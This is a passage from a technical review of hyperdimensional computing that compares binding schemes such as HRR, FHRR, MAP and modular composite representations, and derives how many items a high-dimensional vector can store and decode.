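A permutation can be reversed exactly, and applying the same one to two vectors leaves their similarity unchanged. It can also replace binding when the roles are positions. For example, cats + ρ(chase) + ρ(ρ(dogs)) encodes the sequence "cats chase dogs". Permuting a vector multiplies it by a very simple matrix, so this is a special case of matrix binding, where order matters and repeated roles don't generally cancel.

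Engineers usually choose a cyclic shift, as in the example, because it is easy to compute. But with circular convolution, a cyclic shift can't distinguish a pair from its reverse. Shifting a vector by one place is the same as convolving it with e₁, so ρ(a) ∘ b, ρ(a ∘ b) and a ∘ ρ(b) are all equal. HRR needs a less regular permutation, such as a random one.

### The dollar of Mexico

Kanerva's best-known example of computing with such vectors is the question "What is the dollar of Mexico?" Each country has a record made of three bound pairs:

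U = name ∘ USA + currency ∘ dollar + capital ∘ Washington

X = name ∘ Mexico + currency ∘ peso + capital ∘ Mexico City

In MAP or BSC, one first binds the two whole records to get F = U ∘ X. Multiplying out gives nine terms. In three of them the roles match and cancel:

USA ∘ Mexico + dollar ∘ peso + Washington ∘ Mexico City

The other six terms combine different roles, as in name ∘ currency ∘ USA ∘ peso, and resemble nothing in the codebook. Multiplying F by "dollar" turns dollar ∘ peso into "peso". The other eight terms remain unlike any stored symbol, even where "dollar" cancels, as when currency ∘ dollar ∘ name ∘ Mexico becomes currency ∘ name ∘ Mexico. Without a majority vote on the sums, the answer is the sum of nine nearly perpendicular vectors of equal length, so its cosine with "peso" is about 1/√9, or 0.33. With 10,000 components, that is far above chance, and clean-up finds "peso"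 easily.

The word "currency" doesn't appear in the question, and F can be used to answer others like it. Multiplying F by "Washington" gives "Mexico City", and multiplying it by "peso" gives "dollar". The method only works if both records use the same role vectors. If the Mexican record had an unrelated vector for "money" instead of "currency", the two roles wouldn't cancel and the answer would be noise. So the designer has to decide beforehand which parts of the two countries correspond.

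In FHRR, binding the records doubles the angles of "currency" instead of cancelling them. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that such systems need two steps and both records: unbind "dollar" from U to get "currency", then unbind the result from X. But one stored vector is enough if the designer unbinds U from X instead of binding them. Subtracting the angles then cancels the matching roles, and binding the result to "dollar" gives "peso". Using two steps still helps in any of these schemes because clean-up can restore "currency" exactly after the first. The final answer then has two noise terms instead of eight, and its cosine with "peso" rises to about 0.58.

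### Eleven systems compared

Schlegel and colleagues implemented eleven systems, including three variants of MAP and three that use sparse binary vectors. In their first experiment, they added 2 to 50 vectors from a codebook of 1,000 and checked how many of them were among the closest matches to the sum. In another, they added bound pairs and tried to recover every member of every pair by unbinding. They varied the number of dimensions from 4 to 1,156 and averaged ten runs. The table gives the number of dimensions each system needed for 15 items and for 15 pairs. It omits context-dependent thinning, which they left out of the binding tests because it has no comparable unbinding step.

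| System | 15 vectors | 15 bound pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FHRR | 330 | 340 |
| Sparse binary, shifted block by block | 320 | 410 |
| MAP, sums kept as integers | 470 | 490 |
| HRR | 510 | 520 |
| VTB | 510 | 550 |
| Matrix binding | 510 | 570 |
| Sparse binary, shifted as a whole | 320 | 570 |
| MAP, real numbers cut off at −1 and 1 | 640 | 620 |
| BSC | 750 | 750 |
| MAP, sums reduced to signs | 790 | 780 |

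Binding costs most of the systems almost nothing beyond what superposition already costs. The two sparse systems are the exceptions, needing 28 and 78 percent more dimensions for pairs. (The paper gives 22 and 44 percent because it divides by the larger number.)

The ranking depends on counting dimensions rather than memory. FHRR comes first partly because each of its components is a complex number, with two coordinates instead of one. BSC needs more than twice as many dimensions, but each is a single bit, so its vector takes up only 750 bits. FHRR's 340 angles take up nearly 11,000 bits if each is stored in 32 bits, though it may not need such precise angles. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that memory and computing time per dimension differ greatly, but they chose dimensions as a common basis because both depend on the hardware and the task.

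They also measured how quickly errors build up when unbinding is approximate. Starting from one vector with 1,024 components, they bound up to 40 random vectors to it in turn, then unbound them all and compared the result with the original. VTB preserved the most similarity, followed by HRR and then the real-valued version of MAP.

Two practical tests gave different results. The first was to identify which of 21 languages a sentence was in. Each system gave every letter a random vector, permuted the vector according to the letter's place in a group of three, bound the three vectors, and added up the results for all the groups in a language's training text. Matrix binding, VTB and FHRR reached high accuracy with the fewest dimensions, and HRR did worse than VTB. The choice of permutation may partly explain HRR's lower performance. If it was a cyclic shift, HRR would have given "the" and "eth"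 the same vector.

The second test was visual place recognition, in which a robot matches camera images to places seen earlier, often in another season or at another time of day. Schlegel and colleagues took features from an image-recognition network, bound those of neighbouring images to position vectors, and added them into one vector with 4,096 components. Most systems nearly matched SeqSLAM, an established method that compares sequences image by image, but the sparse systems often did worse. On one comparison of day and night images, their score fell from 0.31 with SeqSLAM to 0.13, while HRR's rose from 0.28 to 0.30. Converting the images to sparse vectors had already reduced their matching performance by about 22 percent, so the test is weak evidence about sparse binding itself.

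### Newer operations

Yeung and colleagues wanted binding to depend on order without using permutation. Their generalized HRR replaces each complex number in FHRR with an m-by-m unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of a rotation. Binding multiplies the matrices at matching positions, and unbinding multiplies by their inverses, so unbinding is exact for a single pair. With m = 1, the scheme is FHRR. Generalized HRR keeps square blocks along the diagonal of the tensor product, while FHRR keeps only the diagonal. Binding takes about m times as many steps as binding FHRR vectors with the same total number of entries.

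In tests on nested dictionaries with 600 entries per vector, larger matrices kept decoding accurate to greater depths. But FHRR-style binding with permutation stayed perfect for longer before its accuracy dropped sharply, whereas generalized HRR began to fail earlier and declined more gradually. Permutation is therefore still the better choice for structures well within the vector's capacity. Generalized HRR also held more products of several bound vectors than FHRR when different orders of the same vectors counted as different items. The difference nearly disappeared when Yeung and colleagues removed the reorderings, so the benefit comes from distinguishing orders rather than from greater storage. *Vector-Space Projection and Unified Complex-Valued Acceleration for Scaling Matrix-Based Brain-Inspired Representations* (2026), which presents hardware for this scheme, describes earlier tests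 of it as small in scale.

Alam and colleagues looked for a binding operation that needs little computation and is numerically stable enough for training neural networks. They replaced the Fourier transform in circular convolution with the Hadamard transform, which uses only additions and subtractions. When they also applied the transform to the input vectors, the transforms cancelled out, leaving component-wise multiplication for binding and component-wise division for unbinding. Dividing by numbers near zero would amplify noise, so they drew each component from a narrow distribution around either +μ or −μ.

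Alam and colleagues' Hadamard-derived linear binding retrieved pairs from a sum about as well as HRR and VTB, and better than MAP. Through long chains of bindings, it kept the length of the vectors and the similarity of the recovered items constant. But it is very close to sign-based MAP, in which every component is +1 or −1. With μ = 1 and N = 1,000, its components differ from +1 or −1 by only about 0.03, and dividing by exactly +1 or −1 is the same as multiplying by it. When Alam's team used the bindings to disguise images sent to an untrusted server, the average classification accuracy was 77.2 percent with the new binding and 75.9 percent with sign-based MAP.

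Javier Snaider and Stan Franklin introduced the modular composite representation in 2014. Its components are whole numbers from 0 to r − 1, which represent r evenly spaced angles. Binding adds corresponding components modulo r, and unbinding subtracts them modulo r. With r = 2 this is BSC, and as r grows it approaches FHRR. Superposition converts the components to points on a circle, adds the points in each position, and rounds the direction of each sum to the nearest allowed angle.

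Angioli, Kymn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations*, gave the scheme its first extensive test. They stored sequences of 10 to 400 symbols in vectors with 500 components. With 2 to 4 bits per component, the scheme decoded the sequences more accurately than integer MAP with 32 bits and came close to FHRR with 128, so using coarse angles loses little accuracy. On 123 classification datasets, a version with 4 bits and 256 components was on average 3.94 percent more accurate than BSC with 1,024 components, which takes the same amount of memory. With 64 components, a quarter of the memory, it was still 1.14 percent more accurate.

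The extra arithmetic also takes less computation than it might seem. If r is a power of two, ordinary overflow handles the wrap-around. For example, when r = 16, 4-bit arithmetic correctly gives 14 + 5 = 3. Angioli and colleagues built an accelerator for the scheme and compared it with a BSC accelerator at matched accuracy. The scheme needed fewer components than BSC, so its accelerator ran about three times as fast on average and used well under half the energy.

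## Signal and noise when one item is read from a sum

Schlegel and colleagues measured by experiment how many dimensions a system needs, but a short calculation predicts much the same numbers. Suppose one vector holds a sequence of M symbols. Each symbol comes from a codebook of D random vectors of +1s and −1s, and is multiplied by a random vector for its position:

x = a₁ ∘ r₁ + a₂ ∘ r₂ + … + a_M ∘ r_M

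Unbinding with r₃ leaves the third symbol, a₃, plus M − 1 terms of crosstalk. Clean-up then picks the codebook entry with the highest score, which here is the dot product divided by N.

The right entry's own term adds exactly 1 to its score. Each of the other M − 1 terms adds the cosine of two unrelated vectors, which has mean 0 and variance 1/N, so the score has mean 1 and variance (M − 1)/N. A wrong entry is unrelated to all M terms, so its score has mean 0 and variance M/N. Unless M is very small, the two variances are practically equal. Each score is a sum over N components, so for large N it closely follows a normal distribution.

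The sensitivity s is the gap between the two means, measured in standard deviations of the noise:

s = 1/√(M/N) = √(N/M)

With N = 1,000 and M = 35, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.19, so s is 5.3.

A gap of 5.3 standard deviations sounds safe, but the right entry has to beat all D − 1 wrong ones. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, give the probability that it does:

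p = ∫ φ(h) [Φ(h + s)]^(D−1) dh

Here φ is the standard normal density, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and h runs from −∞ to ∞. If the noise moves the right entry's score by h standard deviations, a given wrong entry scores lower with probability Φ(h + s). All D − 1 wrong entries score lower with probability Φ(h + s)^(D − 1), and the integral averages this over h. When s is 0, the formula gives 1/D, the accuracy of guessing.

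### How many items fit

The integral has no simple solution when D is larger than 2, but there is a good approximation for cases where errors are rare. Take a single wrong entry. The right score minus the wrong one has mean s and variance 2, so the wrong entry wins with probability 1 − Φ(s/√2), which is at most ½e^(−s²/4). With D − 1 wrong entries, the chance ε that at least one of them wins is at most D − 1 times as large. Setting ε equal to this limit and solving for s² gives

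s² = 4[ln(D − 1) − ln(2ε)]

Frady's team reached the same formula by treating the D − 1 comparisons as independent. The comparisons aren't quite independent, since each uses the same correct entry's score, but this matters little when errors are rare.

Suppose the codebook has 27 entries, for the letters and a space, and the decoder may misread 1 percent of the symbols. Then s² must be 4 × (3.26 + 3.91) = 28.7, and a vector with 1,000 components can hold 1,000/28.7, or about 35 items. This is a little pessimistic because ½e^(−s²/4) overstates the tail of the normal distribution. With a closer fit to the tail, Frady and colleagues obtain

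s² = (4/1.08)[ln(D − 1) − ln(2ε) − 1.07]

which allows about 44 items. Evaluating the integral numerically gives 46 or 47. The tighter formula isn't a guarantee, though, and can be slightly too optimistic for large codebooks.

| Components (N) | Codebook (D) | Error rate (ε) | Items, simple formula | Items, tighter formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 | 1% | 35 | 44 |
| 2,000 | 27 | 1% | 70 | 88 |
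| 1,000 | 27,000 | 1% | 18 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 0.001% | 18 | 21 |

Doubling the number of dimensions, N, doubles the number of items that can be read reliably from the sum. Making the codebook a thousand times larger only roughly halves that number, because it depends on the logarithm of the codebook size, D. Cutting the error rate, ε, by a factor of a thousand reduces it by about as much, since the formula depends on D and ε almost entirely through their ratio. Schlegel's team also found that, with the number of items fixed at ten, the required number of dimensions grew roughly with the logarithm of the codebook's size in every system they tested.

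The error rate here is per symbol. If each of 35 symbols has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the whole sequence is right only about 70 percent of the time. The simple formula gives a limit of 24 symbols for a 99 percent chance of a perfect sequence.

### Why the type of codebook hardly matters

Suppose the components come from some other distribution with mean 0 and variance V. Before any scaling, the right entry's dot product with its own term averages NV, and the crosstalk has variance NMV². Dividing NV by the square root of NMV² gives √(N/M) again. V cancels because larger components increase the signal and the noise by the same factor.

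The distribution does affect one small term. A ±1 vector always has a dot product of exactly N with itself, but the squared length of a Gaussian vector varies from one vector to the next. This raises the variance of the right entry's score from (M − 1)/N to (M + 1)/N, an increase that is negligible for large M. The extra term is larger for sparse codes, in which most components are 0. If each component is nonzero with a probability of 1 percent, the varying number of nonzero components adds as much noise to the right entry's score as 99 more items would. Giving every vector the same number of nonzero components avoids this. Otherwise, M must be well above 99 for the simple law to hold.

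For complex-phase codes such as FHRR, N must count real numbers, so each complex component counts as two. A vector of n complex components therefore has s = √(2n/M).

Frady and colleagues tested this theory by storing random sequences, mostly from an alphabet of 27 symbols, and comparing the share of correct readouts with the integral's prediction. They tested ±1 codes at several values of N and D, Gaussian codes with circular convolution, complex phases with two kinds of binding, and codes bound by random matrices. In each case the simulated accuracy matched the predicted curve. Making the codebook sparser had no visible effect until whole vectors became zero. They also stored the frequencies of letter combinations in *Alice in Wonderland*, using permutation and multiplication to build a vector for each combination, and the errors again matched the theory. Accuracy depends on the number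 of roughly independent vectors in the sum, regardless of whether they stand for words, bound pairs or three-letter combinations.

Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, repeated the test for ±1 codes with 500 components and codebooks of 5, 15 and 100 symbols. The predictions closely matched the results, which were averaged over twenty random codebooks. The replication is useful but not fully independent, because all three researchers who developed the 2018 theory took part.

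Training the codebook doesn't raise the limit either. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, trained both the codes and the readout of a 1,000-unit network to recall sequences. Its accuracy rose to the level predicted for random codes but no higher. In the 2018 experiments, training did help with small alphabets, but adjusting only the readout of a random codebook helped just as much.

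### Sums rounded to signs or angles

The law assumes that the decoder works with the full sum, but some systems keep only part of it. Each of M items has a cosine of about 1/√M with their full sum. If the system keeps only the signs, the cosine falls to about √(2/(πM)) for large M, and the vector needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many components to compensate. In tests by Schlegel and colleagues with 15 items, MAP needed 1.7 times as many dimensions with signs as with integer sums, and BSC needed 1.6 times as many.

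Keeping only the angles of a complex sum increases the required number of components by a smaller factor, 4/π, or 1.27. Since each complex component counts as two real ones, FHRR should need about 300 complex components where integer MAP needs 470 real ones, and the measured number was 330.

The same arithmetic explains why the modular vectors of Angioli and colleagues outperform 32-bit MAP with only a few bits per component. Modular vectors have two real sums per component instead of one, and rounding to an angle loses only part of this advantage. Finer angles soon stop helping because rounding always discards the size of each complex sum.

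### Noise and flipped signs

Physical hardware adds noise of its own. Suppose every component of the sum picks up random noise of variance σ² each time a new item arrives. Frady and colleagues show that the sensitivity becomes

s = √(N / (M(1 + σ²/V)))

Noise with the same variance as the codes halves the number of items that can be stored at a given s. If the noise enters only once, at readout, the formula is s = √(N/(M + σ²/V)), and noise of that strength lowers s only as much as one extra item would.

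If each component has the wrong sign with probability q, then

s = √(N(1 − 2q)² / (M + 2q))

Flipping 10 percent of the signs reduces the numerator to 0.64N and the vector's capacity from 35 items to 22. Losing a component is less harmful than flipping its sign. If 10 percent of the components are missing and the decoder skips them, N falls from 1,000 to 900 and the vector can still hold 31 items. The simulations confirmed the formulas for Gaussian noise and for flipped signs.

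### Bits per dimension

The number of items alone isn't a good measure of capacity, because picking one symbol out of 27,000 conveys more information than picking one out of 27. If all D symbols are equally likely and a readout is right with probability p, it provides

I = p log₂(pD) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)D/(D − 1))

bits of information about the stored symbol. A perfect readout from 27 symbols is worth log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, and a random guess is worth nothing. The information capacity in bits per dimension is the largest value that MI/N can reach.

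Frady and colleagues translate Plate's early analysis into a lower bound of 0.16 bits per dimension. Plate's criterion was stricter than theirs, since it required every stored symbol to score above a threshold and every other symbol to score below it. If the threshold is halfway between the two means, it is s/2 standard deviations from each, so the chance of an error shrinks like e^(−s²/8). When the decoder picks the highest score instead, the chance shrinks like e^(−s²/4), so the same reliability takes half as many dimensions. Plate's criterion also counts some successes as failures, such as when a wrong symbol crosses the threshold but the right one still scores higher.

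At high accuracy, each item carries about log₂ D bits, so the capacity is roughly M log₂ D/N bits per dimension. Inserting the simple formula for s² and letting D grow while ε stays fixed gives 1/(4 ln 2), or 0.36 bits per dimension. The tighter formula raises this to 0.39 and gives 0.27 for a codebook of 27 symbols.

But these formulas hold only when errors are rare, and capacity peaks where errors are more common. The full integral gives a capacity of nearly 0.4 bits per dimension for 27 symbols and more than 0.5 for very large codebooks. For 27 symbols, Frady and colleagues calculated in 2017 that Plate's approximation gives only 0.11. The table shows the integral's predictions for N = 1,000 and D = 27.

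| Items stored | Readouts correct | Bits per item | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 99% | 4.62 | 217 |
| 100 | 85% | 3.47 | 347 |
| 160 | 68% | 2.35 | 376 |
| 250 | 51% | 1.45 | 362 |
| 1,000 | 19% | 0.25 | 247 |

Each new item adds information but makes the others slightly harder to read. Going from 100 to 160 items increases the count by 60 percent and reduces the information per item by only 32 percent, so the total information still rises. A readout that is right two times out of three is still far better than guessing among 27 symbols. Beyond about 165 items, adding more reduces the total.

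By then, about one symbol in three comes out wrong, which makes the readout useless to a system that needs to identify a particular symbol, such as the subject of a sentence. Using the extra information would require redundancy across the items, as in an error-correcting code. If each symbol must be right 99 percent of the time, this codebook yields about 0.22 bits per dimension. For a codebook of fixed size, that figure approaches zero as the permitted error rate approaches zero.

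A single vector with nothing added to it has no crosstalk. The codebook can then contain as many as 2^N random ±1 vectors, and the capacity approaches 1 bit per dimension, even though some of the vectors are duplicates and only about 63 percent of readouts are correct. In a calculation for 100 components, adding a second vector cut the capacity to around 0.5 bits per dimension. The limits for sums also depend on the simple method of reading one position at a time. Kleyko and colleagues reached 1.26 to 1.40 bits per dimension with decoders that do much more computation.

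Bits per dimension also doesn't account for how much memory each dimension uses. When Angioli and colleagues divided the recovered information by the number of stored bits, their modular scheme came first, and FHRR came last because each of its components takes 128 bits. BSC, which uses one bit per component, did better than MAP, which uses three to five.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the codes are independent, but a designer may want "cats" and "dogs" to have similar vectors. Suppose their cosine is c. When the right answer is "cats", "dogs" scores c on average instead of 0. The noise in the two scores is also correlated, which partly offsets the smaller gap between them. For this comparison, the net effect is the same as reducing N to (1 − c)N. With N = 1,000 and 35 items, an unrelated entry outscores the right one about 0.008 percent of the time. At a cosine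 of 0.5 this rises to 0.4 percent, and at 0.9 to 12 percent. The decoder is therefore much more likely to confuse two related words than two unrelated ones, and an average error rate for random codes can hide this.

The position vectors need to be independent too. If a system marks positions by shifting the vector one place at a time, the vector returns to its starting arrangement after N shifts. Two positions N steps apart then have the same code, and the decoder can't tell which of the two symbols came first.

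All items also need to have the same strength. If item i has weight wᵢ, its sensitivity is wᵢ√N divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Doubling one item's weight nearly doubles its sensitivity and lowers that of the others as much as adding three more items to the sum would.

Unequal strengths can be useful when a sequence never ends. If all the weights stay equal, crosstalk grows without limit and eventually every item becomes unreadable. Frady and colleagues therefore analyse a memory that multiplies the old sum by a number λ below 1 before adding each new item. After a long time, the item that arrived K steps ago has

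s = λ^K √(N(1 − λ²))

With N = 1,000, D = 27 and λ = 0.96, the simple formula predicts that the 13 most recent symbols can be read with at most 1 percent error. This is fewer than the 35 that fit in a memory that starts empty and receives no more than that, because faded items still add noise after they become unreadable. Limiting each component to a fixed range has a similar effect, since new items gradually erase the traces of old ones.

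A decoder that chooses the highest-scoring symbol returns one even for an empty position. If some positions may be empty, it needs a threshold below which it reports no symbol, and the threshold creates errors of its own. With N = 1,000, D = 27 and 35 stored symbols, a threshold of 0.5 misses about 0.4 percent of the stored symbols but reports a symbol in nearly 10 percent of the empty positions. Raising it to 0.65 cuts the false reports to 0.7 percent and increases the misses to about 3 percent. Empty positions add no crosstalk, so a long, mostly empty sequence takes up no more capacity than a short, full one with the same number of symbols. Unbinding with the wrong position vector gives pure noise, but without a threshold the decoder still returns one of the 27 symbols.

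## How the limits depend on the structure stored and the decoder

The sensitivity law applies to reading the symbol at a known position with a decoder that compares the unbound vector with every codebook entry. Other tasks can need far more or far fewer dimensions. Suppose a sum in 10,000 dimensions holds 50 random ±1 vectors. An absent symbol's score against the sum has a standard deviation of √(50/10,000), or 0.07, so a threshold of ½ easily separates members from absent symbols.

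The dot product of the two sums, divided by N, estimates how many members they share. The estimate includes 50 × 50 chance terms, so its standard deviation is √(2,500/10,000), or 0.5. Rounding it to the nearest whole number gives the right answer, 0, only about 68 percent of the time, and reaching 99 percent requires about 66,000 components. If an error of up to five members is acceptable, about 660 components are enough.

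### Sums that preserve distances

*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) derives bounds for such tasks from a classic result about random projections. It represents a set as a vector v of D zeros and ones, with a 1 for each member. The squared length of v is then the size of the set, and the dot product of v with another set's vector w is the number of members the two sets share. Let P be the matrix whose columns are the codebook vectors divided by √N. The sum of the members' hypervectors is Pv up to scaling, so superposition is a random projection from D dimensions to N.

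The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma states that when N is on the order of ε⁻² ln(1/δ), the length of Pv is within a fraction ε of the length of v, except with probability δ. The size of the codebook doesn't matter. Preserving lengths also preserves dot products, because

2 v·w = ‖v + w‖² − ‖v‖² − ‖w‖²

For sets with M₁ and M₂ members, the error in the overlap is on the order of ε√(M₁M₂). Rounding removes any error below ½, so an exact count requires ε to be about 1/√(M₁M₂), which makes N proportional to M₁M₂. A membership test is an overlap with a set of one, so the N it requires grows only with M, the size of the set being tested.

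| Task | Sufficient dimension, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Size of a set, within a fraction ε | ε⁻² ln(1/δ) |
| Membership in a set of M, for all D symbols | M ln(D/δ) |
| Exact overlap of two sets | M₁M₂ ln(1/δ) |
| Size of a sequence of sets, within a fraction ε | K²ε⁻² ln(K/(εδ)) |
| Size of a bundle of M bound pairs, within a fraction ε | ε⁻² ln³(M/(εδ)) |

These are upper bounds with unspecified constants. They show how the requirement grows, but they don't give a designer the number of components to use.

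In the row for sequences, cyclic shifts mark the positions, and K is the largest number of times any symbol occurs. Shifted vectors of different symbols are still independent, but a vector and its own shifted copy contain the same random numbers. If no symbol repeats, K is 1 and the sequence needs about as many dimensions as a set.

Bundles of bound pairs need more care because the pairs can depend on each other even when the symbols don't. With ±1 vectors, (a ∘ b) ∘ (b ∘ c) = a ∘ c, so any two of these pairs determine the third. In a sum of all 45 pairs of ten symbols, every pair has +1 in a given component when the ten symbols have the same sign there. The chance of this is 1/512, compared with 2⁻⁴⁵ if the pairs were independent. Out of 10,000 components, about 20 therefore reach the maximum of 45, and each adds 2,025 to the squared length, while an average component adds 45. As a result,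 the length of the sum varies more than it would for independent vectors.

Clarkson and colleagues represent the symbols as points and the pairs as lines between them. Flipping one sign in a symbol's vector changes every pair that contains the symbol, so the number of lines at each point limits how much the sum can change. Because pairs that share a symbol are dependent, the bound includes a cubed logarithm. For products of k symbols, the logarithm's power rises to k + 1, and the constant grows faster than exponentially with k. In an ordinary record, each role has its own random vector and occurs once, so the pairs are independent and this problem doesn't arise.

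### One set or every set

The probability δ in these bounds applies to sets chosen without looking at the codebook. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) also gives a condition for decoding every set of up to M members. If no two codebook vectors have a cosine larger than μ in absolute value, the members of a set add at most Mμ of crosstalk to any score, so a threshold of ½ always separates members from non-members when μ is below 1/(2M).

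For random ±1 vectors, this holds with probability 1 − δ if N is at least 8M² ln(D²/δ). With D = 1,000 symbols, sets of M = 20 and δ = 1 percent, that is about 59,000 components. For a single set fixed in advance, 8M ln(2D/δ) components are enough, which is about 2,000 in the same example.

Most of the gap is real. With 2,000 components, someone who knows the codebook can choose a symbol to leave out, then fill the set with the 20 symbols whose vectors are most similar to that symbol's vector. Their cosines with it average about 2.4 standard deviations above zero, so the absent symbol scores about 1.08, compared with about 1 for a genuine member.

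Deliberate noise is more harmful than random noise. When a vector of 10,000 components holds one of 1,000 symbols, decoding can tolerate random noise about ten times as long as the symbol's vector, according to the bound of Thomas and colleagues. Noise half as long as the symbol's vector can cause an error if it points towards an absent symbol.

### Errors in nested structures

In HRR, errors multiply with depth because each unbinding leaves every frequency component of the filler multiplied by |A|², where A is the role's component at that frequency. For random roles, this factor averages 1, but its square averages 2. After n levels with unrelated roles, the overlap with the original filler is still 1 on average, but the squared length of the result grows to 2ⁿ. For large N, the cosine with the filler is therefore 2^(−n/2), which is 0.5 after two levels and 0.125 after six. Using the same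 role twice gives 0.41 instead of 0.5 because the second pass distorts the same frequencies in the same way as the first.

Some loss remains even with an exact inverse. Suppose each phrase has two parts, and a designer scales it to length 1 before inserting it into a larger phrase. Each level then divides a word's strength by √2, so the cosine of a word six levels down is again 0.125. Rounding each phrase to signs loses more, because it halves the cosine at every level.

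Repeated rounding also damages a flat list. Clarkson and colleagues analyse a sum rounded to signs after each addition. After ten vectors, the cosine between the first vector and the result is only 0.002, compared with about 0.25 if the sum is rounded once at the end. Angioli and colleagues likewise advise postponing rounding until the last addition for modular vectors.

Clean-up between steps stops noise from accumulating. In the tree for "cats chase dogs", unbinding "right" gives a noisy vector for "chase dogs". If clean-up replaces it with the stored vector for that phrase, the next unbinding starts without noise. The codebook therefore has to contain phrases as well as words, and a system that builds a new phrase has to store its vector. Clean-up can pick the wrong phrase, and then everything the system reads from that phrase is wrong. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, ten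 steps in a row succeed about 90 percent of the time.

### Better decoders

Even without nesting, a decoder wastes information if it compares each position with the codebook separately. Kleyko and colleagues compared ten decoders on random sequences stored in 500-component vectors, using permutations to mark the positions.

The least-squares readout, or Wiener filter, still reads each position separately, but it first multiplies the sum by the inverse of its covariance matrix. With M positions and D symbols, the sum could contain any of MD vectors. If MD is less than N, the number of components, a linear readout can detect one of these vectors without interference from the rest, much like the exact unbinding vectors of a tensor product. Once MD is well above N, the crosstalk is nearly equal in all directions, so multiplying by the inverse makes little difference. With 500 components, MD reaches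 N at 100 positions for a codebook of 5 symbols, but at 5 positions for a codebook of 100.

The least-squares readout helps most when the vector stores arbitrary real numbers. Frady and colleagues show that if a vector holds as many numbers as it has components (N), the ordinary readout returns noise as strong as the signal. The least-squares readout can recover nearly N numbers accurately, until noise in the hardware sets the limit. But it requires inverting a matrix, which takes on the order of N³ steps and took more than 14 hours for N = 8,000.

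Another approach, called explaining away, decodes every position, then decodes each one again after subtracting the estimates for all the others. A correct estimate removes its crosstalk completely, but a wrong one leaves the true item in place and adds another, doubling the crosstalk from that position. If wrong guesses behaved like random vectors, the method would therefore help as long as fewer than half were wrong. For example, a 1,000-component vector holding 100 letters is decoded with 85 percent accuracy at first. Subtraction would leave as much crosstalk as 2 × 15 = 30 items, few enough for an error rate below 1 percent. With 250 letters, about half the guesses are wrong and subtraction gains almost nothing. Kleyko and colleagues did find a critical accuracy below which performance collapsed.

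Matching pursuit subtracts only the most certain estimate, the one with the largest gap between its two best cosines, and then decodes the remaining positions again. This kept decoding accurate for longer sequences and made the eventual decline more gradual.

Sparse recovery solves for the whole sequence at once. Let A be the matrix of all MD candidate vectors, and let x be a list with a 1 for each vector that is in the sum y. Then Ax = y has N equations and usually many more unknowns, so ordinary algebra gives no unique answer. But only M entries of x differ from zero. The LASSO method uses this by minimising

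‖Ax − y‖ + λ Σ|xᵢ|

where a larger λ pushes more entries to zero. The decoder then picks the largest entry for each position.

Hybrids that combine LASSO, least squares and matching pursuit gave the best results. The table compares these results with the highest rates Hersche and colleagues reported in 2021.

| Codebook size | Earlier best, bits per dimension | Hybrid decoders, bits per dimension |
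|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

Rates above 1 bit per dimension are possible because each component of the sum is an integer that takes up several bits. With 100 symbols, 1.26 bits per dimension is 630 bits, as much information as 95 perfectly decoded symbols. One-by-one comparison can recover about 18 symbols from the same vector with 1 percent error.

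The hybrids needed several orders of magnitude more operations than one-by-one comparison. They also have to decode the whole sequence even if a system needs only one symbol. For a sequence of M symbols, explaining away repeats the basic readout up to M times per round, and matching pursuit up to M(M + 1)/2 times.

The advantage also depends on a clean, linear sum. When Kleyko and colleagues added strong noise, one-by-one comparison rose above chance at higher noise levels than the other methods, at least for the smaller codebooks. When they limited each component to a fixed range, explaining away did worse than the simple readout it started from. When each component could take only three values, the simple readouts were the best choice.

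### Choosing how fast to forget

In an endless memory that multiplies the old sum by λ at each step, a small λ erases items too soon and a large one lets too much crosstalk build up. Suppose a designer wants to read the item from K steps ago as reliably as possible. Its squared sensitivity is Nλ^(2K)(1 − λ²), which is largest when

λ² = K/(K + 1)

For large K, the squared sensitivity is then about N/(eK), where e is 2.718. For a memory that starts empty and holds M items, it is N/M. At the same reliability, items can therefore be retrieved from only 1/e, or 37 percent, as far back in an endless memory.

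The time constant τ = −1/ln λ is the number of steps it takes an item's strength to fall to 37 percent. At the best λ, τ is about 2K, or twice the age of the oldest item the system needs. Frady and colleagues derive an equivalent rule for streams of real numbers.

The memory with 1,000 components and 13 readable symbols at λ = 0.96 has a time constant of about 24 steps. Lowering λ to 0.90 reduces the number of readable symbols to 9. At 0.99, even the newest symbol misses the 1 percent error target, because the crosstalk from old items is too strong.

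The time constant also has to grow in proportion to N. If λ stays at 0.96, each doubling of N adds only eight or nine readable symbols, whereas adjusting λ doubles their number. Hardware noise makes a shorter time constant preferable.

If a memory for ±1 codes instead limits each component to whole numbers between −κ and κ, its time constant is about ⅔κ². For κ = 6, the exact formula gives a time constant of 27 steps. Each component then has 13 possible values, so it fits in 4 bits. Frady and colleagues found that the two kinds of memory perform similarly when their time constants match.

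### Codebooks with similar symbols

All these calculations assume unrelated codebook vectors, which suit names better than quantities. If every temperature had an unrelated vector, the vectors for 20 and 21 degrees would be as different as those for 20 and 90 degrees, and a classifier could learn nothing about one temperature from its neighbours.

A common way to give nearby values similar vectors is to start with a random ±1 vector for the lowest value. Each higher value gets a copy of the previous vector with a few more signs flipped. No sign is flipped twice, and half have been flipped by the top of the range. The cosine between two values' vectors therefore falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the values move apart.

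A record can store n such values, each bound to a random vector for its feature, such as temperature or pressure. Thomas and colleagues prove that the squared distance between two records, divided by 2N, approximates the sum of the absolute differences between their values when each feature is scaled from 0 to 1. A system can therefore compare records without decoding them. Angioli and colleagues used this kind of code in their classification tests.

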